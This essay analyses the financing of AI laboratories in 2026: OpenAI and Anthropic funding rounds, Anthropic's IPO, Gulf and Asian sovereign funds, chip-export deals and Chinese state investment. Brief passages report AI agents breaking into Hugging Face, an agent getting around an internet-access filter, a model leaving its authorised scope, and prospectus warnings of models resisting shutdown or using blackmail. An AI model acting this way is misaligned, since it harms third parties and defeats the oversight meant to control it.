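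OpenAI's March announcement praised GPT-5.4, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $110 billion of the $122 billion in February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). News from March can therefore explain at most the remaining $12 billion. The valuation before the new money stayed at $730 billion from February to March.

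Anthropic's May round likewise included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, of which $5 billion came from Amazon. The remaining $10 billion matches the amount that Google had agreed to invest, as reported by Business Standard (2026). Google's investment was to be made at a valuation of $350 billion, the same as Anthropic's pre-money valuation in February, although other investors were offering to invest at $800 billion or more. At $800 billion, the stake Google was getting for $10 billion would have been worth about $23 billion. Google may have got the lower price through an earlier agreement, or in return for the chips and computing it supplies.

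Google also planned to invest up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain performance targets. A contract like this lets an investor wait for evidence without giving up the chance to invest. It also ties later funding to results automatically, though the public can't tell whether Google's targets concern revenue, computing or what the models can do.

### Why capability and revenue are hard to separate

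In its March announcement, OpenAI described the connection as a "flywheel" in which more computing produces more intelligent models, the models make better products, the products bring in users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing. If this is right, investors who respond only to revenue are also responding to capability, after a delay.

Revenue can follow a product's release quickly. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in May 2025, and nine months later its run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion. Better models contributed to that revenue, as did the software around them and the sales staff who persuaded companies to try the product. An investor who saw only the revenue figure couldn't tell how much each contributed. Even the one benchmark that Anthropic cited in February 2026, GDPval-AA, measures performance on economically valuable work such as finance and law.

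The investor's forecast of revenue also depends on capability. Suppose investors in May were willing to pay $10 for each dollar of run-rate revenue they expected a year later. A $965 billion valuation would then require run-rate revenue to roughly double, from $47 billion to $97 billion. Revenue had been growing by around 50% a month that spring, much faster than the forecast required. Even so, the forecast makes sense only if Anthropic's next models keep up, because customers can switch to a competitor's model.

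Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer. Its run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to about $71 billion at the end of September, or roughly 9% a month. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown partly on the models, writing that customers had disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He estimated from prediction markets that the third-quarter revenue figure lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, because traders already knew from public experience that its models had lost ground in practical use.

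### OpenAI's incidents and its autumn round

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR later found that about 700 agents took part. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access.

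On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A day later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg had earlier reported that a valuation of $1.2 trillion was under discussion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

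The $1.4 trillion valuation was what OpenAI hoped to get in early talks, before investors had responded, so it does not show that they ignored the danger or liked it. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*, CNBC reported in October a round of up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By 6 November OpenAI had received about $11 billion at that valuation, and the whole round could reach $20 billion.

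OpenAI therefore accepted a valuation about 11% below its target, and at least a third less money. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report, gave three reasons for the change in mood: falling AI shares, doubts about spending on infrastructure, and possible new obstacles to data centres after the US midterm elections. It didn't mention the attack, the pauses or the shelved model. CNBC had reported the lower valuation weeks before the Nasdaq fell sharply on 5 November, so that fall can't explain the valuation, but it may have reduced the amount raised.

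In early November, Anthropic's prospective buyers were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion, 13–20% less than the $1.5 trillion they had discussed before, according to Hindustan Times. If investors had mainly been worried about dangerous incidents, OpenAI's valuation should have fallen more than Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's starting figure was its own target, while Anthropic's came from prospective buyers. Anthropic had also had incidents of its own, and disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

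OpenAI's revenue probably did a lot to reassure investors. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that revenue was approaching $70 billion a year when the company sought the money, nearly three times the rate in March. The figure is uncertain because it came from unnamed sources, but investors in the round could presumably check it.

The pauses may also have seemed inexpensive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-week delay reduces the present value of a model's payoff by about 0.4%, and a one-year delay reduces it by 9%. In the earlier example of a $10 billion run with a $100 billion payoff, a one-year delay would raise the required chance of success from 10% to 11%. The loss would be much greater if a competitor took OpenAI's customers during the delay.

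Safety incidents could still reduce investment through their political effects. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier laboratory could lead to public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors who feared new limits on data centres after the election may have been responding partly to such a backlash, though people also oppose data centres for local reasons such as electricity prices.

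The incidents' largest financial effect may have been OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale. The company had filed confidential papers for the sale in June. Altman said the delay was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and he also told an audience that he wanted to "get our feet under us" first. He might have had other reasons to avoid publishing OpenAI's accounts. But if his explanation is true, evidence of danger kept OpenAI out of the market in which Anthropic then raised more than $100 billion.

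OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed. OpenAI expected to close the rest of its funding round within weeks of the first payment, and was working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors. It had raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks in March.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, four days after announcing the $65 billion round. On 10 November it set a price range of $70–78 a share, a day after it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company promoted them for their speed and lower cost. Eight days later it sold the shares for $83 each. The new model may have encouraged buyers. But the price range already implied a higher valuation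 than buyers had been discussing the week before, and Anthropic chose the release date.

Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering consisted of 980 million shares, of which existing holders sold about 24 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion went to the company. The banks that managed the sale also had an option to buy 147 million more shares, which Moran (2026) valued at $12.2 billion in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The business partners' $26 billion was separate.

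At $78 a share, Anthropic would have been worth $1.02 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.41 trillion counting employees' options and other potential shares as well. Private rounds usually count potential shares, so the fairest comparison with May's $965 billion valuation is the $1.5 trillion implied by the final price.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Anthropic got no extra money from the jump, although at the opening price the 956 million shares it had sold to the public were worth about $27 billion more than it had received for them. The higher price will help if Anthropic sells more stock later.

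Anthropic said it would use the money for "general corporate purposes", including computing, infrastructure and staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Anthropic's managers therefore decide how to spend it, and buyers of the stock couldn't choose to fund a particular training run.

### What public shareholders can find out

A private investor can refuse to invest until a laboratory shows it unpublished results, and can demand targets like Google's, but someone who buys a few shares on the Nasdaq can't negotiate anything. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), which would be about $16 billion at the offer price.

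Disclosure rules partly offset this. Under the US rule Regulation FD, a listed company that gives important information to selected investors generally has to publish it too, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic can therefore still show a new model to Google or Amazon as a business partner, but it can't give important information privately to a fund that is free to trade on it.

Disclosure rules don't require a listed company to announce every important result immediately. A laboratory could finish a much better model and keep it private for months, as long as it doesn't mislead investors. But it has to publish accounts every quarter, and if it sells new shares, its prospectus can't leave out important facts. Public shareholders will therefore see revenue every quarter but learn about capabilities mostly when the company chooses to release a model.

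Even professional analysts lacked basic facts before the prospectus. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, couldn't tell whether the founders would control the votes or whether the trust that helps govern Anthropic would keep its role. It scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the prospectus could change the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5.

The prospectus answered those questions and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. Anthropic warned that its models might "resist shutdown", use blackmail to stay in operation or break into other organisations' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* noted that the company gave recent cybersecurity incidents as an example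 of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than any insurer would cover.

Some of these warnings are also claims about capability. Anthropic wrote that its models already contribute to its research, and that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models and make them safe. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. An optimistic investor could read the same passages as a forecast of very fast progress.

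The length of the list shows little about how likely Anthropic thinks each danger is. Companies can be sued over risks they leave out, so they have good reason to list even remote ones. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary.

Anthropic told investors not to expect comparable revenue growth in future and said it would depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

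Shareholders must also guess how willing Anthropic is to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't otherwise slow its progress unless the whole industry did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. A long pause would be expensive because Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing it has contracted.

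Public shareholders can't make that choice for the company. The seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust elects a majority of the board. Investors who think Anthropic is moving too fast or too slowly can sell, but that would affect training only if the share price fell far enough to make raising new money expensive.

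## Sovereign wealth funds as investors in AI laboratories

Governments own or back several of the investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. A sovereign wealth fund can pay for a large part of a funding round by itself, and it may want things that other shareholders don't, such as access to chips or influence in Washington. News about AI capabilities could therefore affect its investment decisions differently from a venture fund's.

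The clearest example is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. These holdings made the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the Gulf state most exposed to privately owned AI laboratories, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

### MGX and its stakes

The $385 billion sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

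The idea for MGX dates from 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence that a public release can help create a new funder. But Abu Dhabi was already interested in AI. G42 had existed since 2018, and a state research institute had announced a large Arabic language model in April 2022. ChatGPT may have had more effect on how much Abu Dhabi wanted to spend, and on what, than on whether it wanted to spend at all.

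Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* mentions that MGX took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024. That was 22 months after ChatGPT's release. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a frontier training run would have grown about fivefold in that time.

MGX co-led OpenAI's March 2026 round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). It also joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. It co-led Anthropic's February round, joined the company's May round and bought more shares at the listing.

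A spokesperson said that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the first day's closing price of $97.17. MGX hasn't published what it paid, but GIC's investment allows an estimate. GIC put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic for shares worth about $15 billion at the offer price, or $17.6 billion at that close. If MGX made the same return, it invested about $7 billion and its stake was worth about $27 billion. If MGX bought at lower prices than GIC, it invested less.

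None of the $20 billion gain went to Anthropic, but MGX could still sell shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere in AI. The gain could shrink quickly. Anthropic's shares fell 9% the next day, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That fall would have cut the estimated value of MGX's stake by more than $2 billion.

### Why MGX is only partly a sovereign fund

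In mid-2026, MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. Dina reported that the money came from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. MGX raises money from others and invests it alongside its Abu Dhabi backers, whereas a traditional sovereign fund mostly invests its government's money.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls MGX state-owned, while NDTV calls it a private investment firm. People close to the UAE's government control MGX, but outsiders supply a good part of the money in its $49 billion fund. MGX hasn't published how much came from each group.

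MGX has outside investors, which may make it less patient than a fund that invests only a state's savings and could hold the same shares for decades. In October 2026 its board discussed selling some holdings to return money to its investors early, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

A pension fund that commits money to MGX relies mainly on public evidence about AI and on MGX's record. MGX then chooses the companies, often after talking to their managers. Public enthusiasm can therefore increase the money available for frontier training even if private information determines which laboratory gets it.

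### Other sovereign funds

Most of these funds don't publish what they paid for their stakes in laboratories:

| Fund | Laboratories | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Not published; about $7 billion in Anthropic on the estimate above |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | More than $4.5 billion |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Only participation known |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic, xAI | Only participation known |
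| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Semafor names it as a backer without an amount |

GIC owns about 1% of Anthropic, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*. Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, is on Anthropic's list of significant investors for the May round.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) first invested in Anthropic during its $13 billion round of September 2025 and joined both later private rounds, Zawya reported. Maceda reported in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* that QIA confirmed the first investment without giving an amount.

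Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) backs HUMAIN, which builds data centres and AI systems. HUMAIN holds a stake in xAI and also has its own uses for AI, so its managers may learn as much from their own engineers as from xAI's published results.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the largest, at around $2 trillion. It mostly holds listed shares and bonds, and can buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board intends to list. It therefore had little opportunity to invest in the laboratories before 2026. It usually owns a little over 1% of each large listed company. If it owned 1.3% of each of the four American companies that together planned $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, its share of that spending would be about $9 billion, nearly as much as MGX plans to invest in a year.

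Norway's sovereign wealth fund can't direct spending by the companies it invests in, and its holdings closely follow a market index. When it buys shares on an exchange, the money goes to the previous owner. A striking demonstration of AI could raise the value of its holdings by billions without giving any laboratory more money for training.

### Shares, data centres and persuading others

A laboratory can spend the money from new shares on anything, including a training run. GIC's $4.5 billion is about 3% of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by mid-2026, and MGX's estimated investment is about 5%. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion and agreed to add up to $20 billion, while Google had committed up to $40 billion, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026). The technology companies also bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing,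 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*, which named no sovereign fund among the buyers.

Sovereign funds may matter more as investors in data centres than in AI laboratories. In 2024, BlackRock, Microsoft and the UAE fund MGX set up a partnership to invest in data centres, and the partners later joined the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers. MGX became Aligned's largest shareholder, according to Kruppa and Gardizy in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*.

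Most of the $40 billion went to Aligned's previous owners, so the figure overstates how much computing capacity the deal added. The buyers then committed another $5 billion to expand the business, which is a closer measure of new construction. Even this capacity could serve ordinary cloud customers instead of a laboratory.

Debt can increase the assets that a sovereign fund's contribution supports. Kuwait's sovereign fund is an investor in a fund run by the Canadian company Brookfield. The Brookfield fund had raised $5 billion of its $10 billion target at its first close. With borrowing and money from co-investors, it aims to buy up to $100 billion of AI infrastructure, according to Weil, a law firm that advised Brookfield. Each dollar committed to the fund could support up to $10 of assets, but lenders would have to agree to provide much of the rest.

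Some of the projects are more closely connected to particular laboratories. MGX and its French partners plan up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France, to which the French laboratory Mistral will have priority access. They originally planned a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, and The National (2026) reported that a second campus would double the initial investment. In August 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with GIC and Macquarie, an Australian asset manager, to build data centres.

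A sovereign fund can also anchor a funding round by committing early to a large share of it. An anchor helps set the price and checks the company's accounts, so smaller investors can rely on its work. In the threshold example, an outsider who gave a run a 5% chance of success needed at least a 10% chance to invest. Suppose the outsider knows that the anchor would invest 80% of the time if the run would succeed and 30% of the time if it would fail. When the anchor invests, the outsider's estimate rises to about 12%, so it invests too.

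If the anchor mainly wants chips or political influence, it might invest 80% of the time before a success and 70% of the time before a failure. Its investment would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance of success only to about 6%, too little to change the outsider's decision. An outsider who mistook such an investment for a sign of confidence would therefore be too willing to invest.

GIC co-led Anthropic's February and May funding rounds, and MGX co-led the February one. Anthropic was turning down offers in April, so it isn't clear that it needed either fund to attract other investors. In data centres, BlackRock announced that Kuwait's fund had joined the BlackRock and MGX partnership after its launch. This fits the idea that sovereign funds follow one another, though Kuwait could have had its own reasons.

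### How much could the Gulf funds add?

MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion and plans to invest around $10 billion a year, according to NDTV. That $10 billion is about 1.4% of the four companies' planned capital expenditure in 2026, but it would cover a third of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February, or 15% of the $65 billion it raised in May. MGX also buys data centres, chip companies, software companies and drug developers, so a laboratory would get much less than the full amount.

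The older Gulf funds have far more money. The table shows what they could provide if they moved 5% of their assets into AI:

| Funds | Assets | 5% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala and QIA | $965 billion | $48 billion |
| The same and PIF | about $1.9 trillion | about $93 billion |
| The same, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Kuwait's fund | about $3.9 trillion | about $193 billion |

These totals assume about $900 billion for PIF and $1 trillion each for the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Kuwait's fund. The last two don't publish full accounts, so their figures are rough outside estimates. The table excludes MGX because its money comes partly from Mubadala and other regional funds, so including it would count some dollars twice.

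Spread over four years, $193 billion would be about $48 billion a year. This is less than 7% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, but nearly half of what Anthropic's contracts require in an average year through 2030. The Gulf could therefore keep one more laboratory at the frontier for some years, though it couldn't match the hyperscalers.

A shift of this size is difficult because much of the funds' wealth is in property, private companies and domestic businesses that they can't sell quickly without accepting a low price. Their governments also expect them to pay for projects at home. PIF in particular has to finance much of Saudi Arabia's plan to reduce its dependence on oil.

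Income from oil and gas is unreliable. The UAE has exported roughly three million barrels of oil a day in recent years. At that level, a $10 fall in the price per barrel reduces income by about $11 billion a year, slightly more than MGX plans to invest annually. The war with Iran may also lead Gulf governments to keep more money for defence and repairs.

Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) noted that when QIA announced its first Anthropic investment, it already planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as its total assets at the time. If QIA moved 5% of its assets to American AI, that would equal only about seven months of the planned investment. QIA would presumably count this money towards the $500 billion, so news about AI might change what it bought in the United States without increasing the total.

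### What information do they act on?

The funds mostly explain their investments in terms of customers and revenue. MGX cited OpenAI's "accelerating product momentum and revenue growth" when it added to its stake in 2025 (Khan, 2025, *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*). In October 2026, its board again noted strong revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic.

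A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA chose Anthropic because it saw the company as a leader in business AI and programming. It also regarded language models as infrastructure for other software, like mobile networks. An investor could have reached both conclusions from public information.

GIC used private evidence too. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* reports that Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly stood out when GIC spoke to customers, and that Anthropic's technical capabilities had increased GIC's confidence. A fund that owns parts of hundreds of companies can ask their managers which model they use and whether it is worth the price. It could therefore learn about demand before a laboratory publishes its revenue, without a secret briefing from the laboratory. However, Emanuel was writing the day after Anthropic's successful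 listing, when GIC had a strong incentive to present the investment as well judged.

American law gives foreign funds a reason to prefer commercial information over technical information. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. A 2018 law allows it to examine some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A stake can qualify if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information.

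Financial results don't count as technical information under these rules, so a sovereign fund runs less risk of a review by asking about revenue than by asking how a laboratory trains its models. Scores from an unreleased model are probably acceptable too, because nobody could build the model from them. Screening limits what foreign funds learn about methods much more than what they learn about results.

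Governments may also invest for reasons that have little to do with expected profit. The UAE wants American chips and good relations with Washington. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that a UAE delegation was trying to deepen its engagement with American companies when Anthropic listed. MGX also took a stake in the joint venture that kept TikTok operating in America, a deal with political value to the White House.

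In the threshold rule, political benefits reduce the net cost of investing, just as chip sales do for Nvidia. If Abu Dhabi thought a $10 billion investment would bring it $3 billion worth of chip access and goodwill, it should need only a 7% chance of a $100 billion payoff, instead of 10%. It would then be less likely to withdraw after bad news about a model. Good news could raise both the expected payoff and the value of chips that can run such models.

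The evidence doesn't show how much weight MGX gives to politics. MGX has made a large gain on Anthropic, so an investor interested only in money could have made the same choice. A better test would be a laboratory whose prospects worsened while the political reasons for supporting it stayed the same, but this hasn't yet happened to any of the three laboratories MGX has invested in.

### Anthropic's change of policy on Gulf money

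Anthropic at first refused money from the region on moral and national security grounds. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that Amodei cited national security when he rejected Saudi funds in 2024.

That policy couldn't keep Gulf investors out entirely. The collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned Anthropic shares, which its bankruptcy estate sold in 2024. A company owned by Mubadala was the largest buyer, at about $500 million, and the Dubai businessman Hussain Sajwani's group bought $50 million of shares. The money went to FTX's estate, so none of it funded Anthropic's training.

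In July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his message, in which he admitted that this would enrich dictators and wrote that keeping all bad people from benefiting was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and linked access to that money with staying at the frontier. QIA invested two months later, in a round that opened Anthropic to money it had "previously ignored", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

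In his message, Amodei links the change more to the cost of competing than to anything new about the Gulf governments. Anthropic probably understood its own models better than any investor did. It concluded that the next ones would cost more than its existing supporters might provide, so it accepted funders it had earlier refused. In this case, private information may have increased the supply of money by changing which funders the laboratory would accept.

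Critics think the decision contradicts Anthropic's politics. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the company's May 2026 paper argued that democracies must lead in AI but didn't mention that Abu Dhabi's monarchy owned part of Anthropic. The paper criticised China for using AI to censor and repress people. The monarchy, which has a similar record, would profit from Anthropic's success and could spend the profits as it liked.

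Anthropic's defenders can reply that owning shares is different from controlling a model. Anthropic's founders keep just over half of the votes, so a fund with 1% of the shares has only about 0.5% of the votes. If OpenAI and xAI accept Gulf money and Anthropic doesn't, the same governments still profit from AI, and a laboratory that takes safety seriously may fall behind.

Funds can also have influence without votes. A laboratory that expects to need money every year has reason to avoid offending a fund that can invest several billion dollars, even if the fund makes no threats. This pressure should be weakest when many other investors want to buy, as they did in 2026, and strongest when AI shares fall and the laboratory still has contracts to pay.

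Chip exports are a useful test of that influence, because the UAE wanted looser controls and Anthropic supported strict ones. After QIA and MGX had invested, Anthropic still called for the United States to protect its lead over authoritarian governments. But its May paper focused on China, so its Gulf investors had little reason to object.

Gulf money probably made little difference to the size of Anthropic's training runs in 2026. By the end of June, the company held $131.7 billion, far more than all its sovereign investors are likely to have invested. Gulf money may have mattered more in 2025, when the company was smaller, and large reserves may also have helped it persuade suppliers to sign long contracts. Amodei's decision to accept the money was reasonable if he doubted that other investors would provide enough, but within a year those doubts proved mostly unnecessary.

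### Chips in return for investment

Companies need an American licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to build a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised to pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. In November, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42 and the same number to HUMAIN.

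This agreement explicitly tied Gulf investment in data centres to chips, but its public terms didn't require MGX to buy shares in laboratories. The UAE can also offer things other than investment. In July 2026, a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributed a further relaxation of the chip rules to the UAE's support in the conflict with Iran.

Supporters of chip exports argue that Gulf states will build data centres anyway, and that selling them American chips keeps them from relying on Chinese ones. Nvidia and Microsoft thought strict rules would reduce American influence (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). The United States can also attach security conditions to a licence and refuse the buyer another if it breaks them.

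Opponents worry that companies could pass the chips, or remote access to them, to China. Anthropic warned about smuggling in 2025, and Nvidia dismissed its examples as "tall tales". Opponents also worry that the United States will have less leverage once the data centres are running, because chips already in Abu Dhabi are much harder to withdraw than a promise of future ones.

The effect on frontier training depends on who uses the campus. If the UAE trains its own models there, a new competitor gets chips that an American laboratory might have bought. If OpenAI or another American company rents the machines, the Gulf supplies money, electricity and land for an existing programme. Either way, while chips are scarce, the agreement mainly changes where they go.

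## Governments as funders, from AlphaGo to 2026

A government can also pay for AI directly, from taxes or through banks it controls, and it doesn't need to make a profit. So it could fund a training run that every private investor had turned down. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go, is the usual example of a demonstration that prompted a government to act.

### Did AlphaGo cause China's 2017 plan?

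AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, in May 2017. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), citing *The New York Times*, called the Go defeats a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The investor Kai-Fu Lee noted in *AI Superpowers* that the plan came less than two months after Ke resigned his last game against AlphaGo.

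The order of events makes Ke's defeat an unlikely cause:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy includes AI among 11 priority fields |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese government bodies publish a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI policy |
| February 2017 | China adds AI to its list of large national research projects |
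| March 2017 | The science minister, Wan Gang, says that a national AI plan is being drafted |
| 27 May 2017 | Ke Jie loses his last game |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan |
| 20 July 2017 | It releases the plan |

The completion date, 42 days after Ke's defeat, comes from a translation of the State Council's *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). That is very little time to produce a document that, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, was drafted by experts from across the bureaucracy.

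Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate, because it came 16 months before the plan. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that the match had deeply impressed politicians. But one of the plan's main authors was probably already at work. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist, proposed and led a study of what he called "AI 2.0" and then played a "pivotal role" in drafting the plan, according to a biography published by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) made suggestions for China's AI development a year before the plan appeared. Pan later headed the committee that advised the government on the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*.

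Wu, Lu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, write as experts who took part in various stages of the plan, and they date it from 2015 to 2030. That start date is earlier than AlphaGo's public announcement in January 2016, but the dates may only describe a planning period, so they don't prove that drafting began in 2015.

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, explained it in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* without mentioning AlphaGo. They called it "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning, with many goals and little detail on how to reach them. They also thought the interests of the science ministry, which was losing influence, had helped shape it. The plan tied AI to nearly all the ministry's other programmes and gave the ministry a new office.

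AlphaGo most likely helped Pan and the ministry win support for something they already wanted, much as BERT helped Microsoft's executives persuade their board. It may also have made the goals more ambitious. No published document shows what the State Council would have approved without AlphaGo.

The effect on investment is even less certain. Kai-Fu Lee wrote that Chinese venture capitalists responded to the plan by investing record sums, and that they supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year. Creemers and colleagues expected private companies to lead China's AI development, with or without a government plan.

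### Chinese state money after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 is a more recent test. Two of the largest Chinese funding announcements of 2025 came too early to be responses to the excitement that followed its release. A national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) was set up on 17 January, three days before R1 came out. On 23 January, before American chip shares fell, Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) over five years.

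DeepSeek's earlier work may still have influenced officials. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier on the day of R1's release, so the government had noticed DeepSeek before most foreign investors did. A larger state venture fund followed in March 2025. It is intended to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years and covers other technologies besides AI.

The Chinese government also had reasons to invest that were unrelated to DeepSeek. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as tensions with the United States grew. State money partly filled that gap. Wang adds that China had used state capital in the same way to build its solar and electric car industries.

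Announcements are also easier to count than spending. In October 2026 Bank of China's chairman, Ge Haijiao, said that the bank had provided more than 660 billion yuan ($99 billion) to over 5,200 companies in the AI supply chain, according to 金融界's *中国银行董事长葛海蛟：中行累计为20万家企业提供科技贷款支持* (2026). If it all counts towards the 1 trillion yuan, the bank provided two-thirds of the promised money in about a third of the time. But the average is only about $19 million per company, and an AI supply chain can include makers of cables and cooling equipment, so very little of the money can have paid for frontier training.

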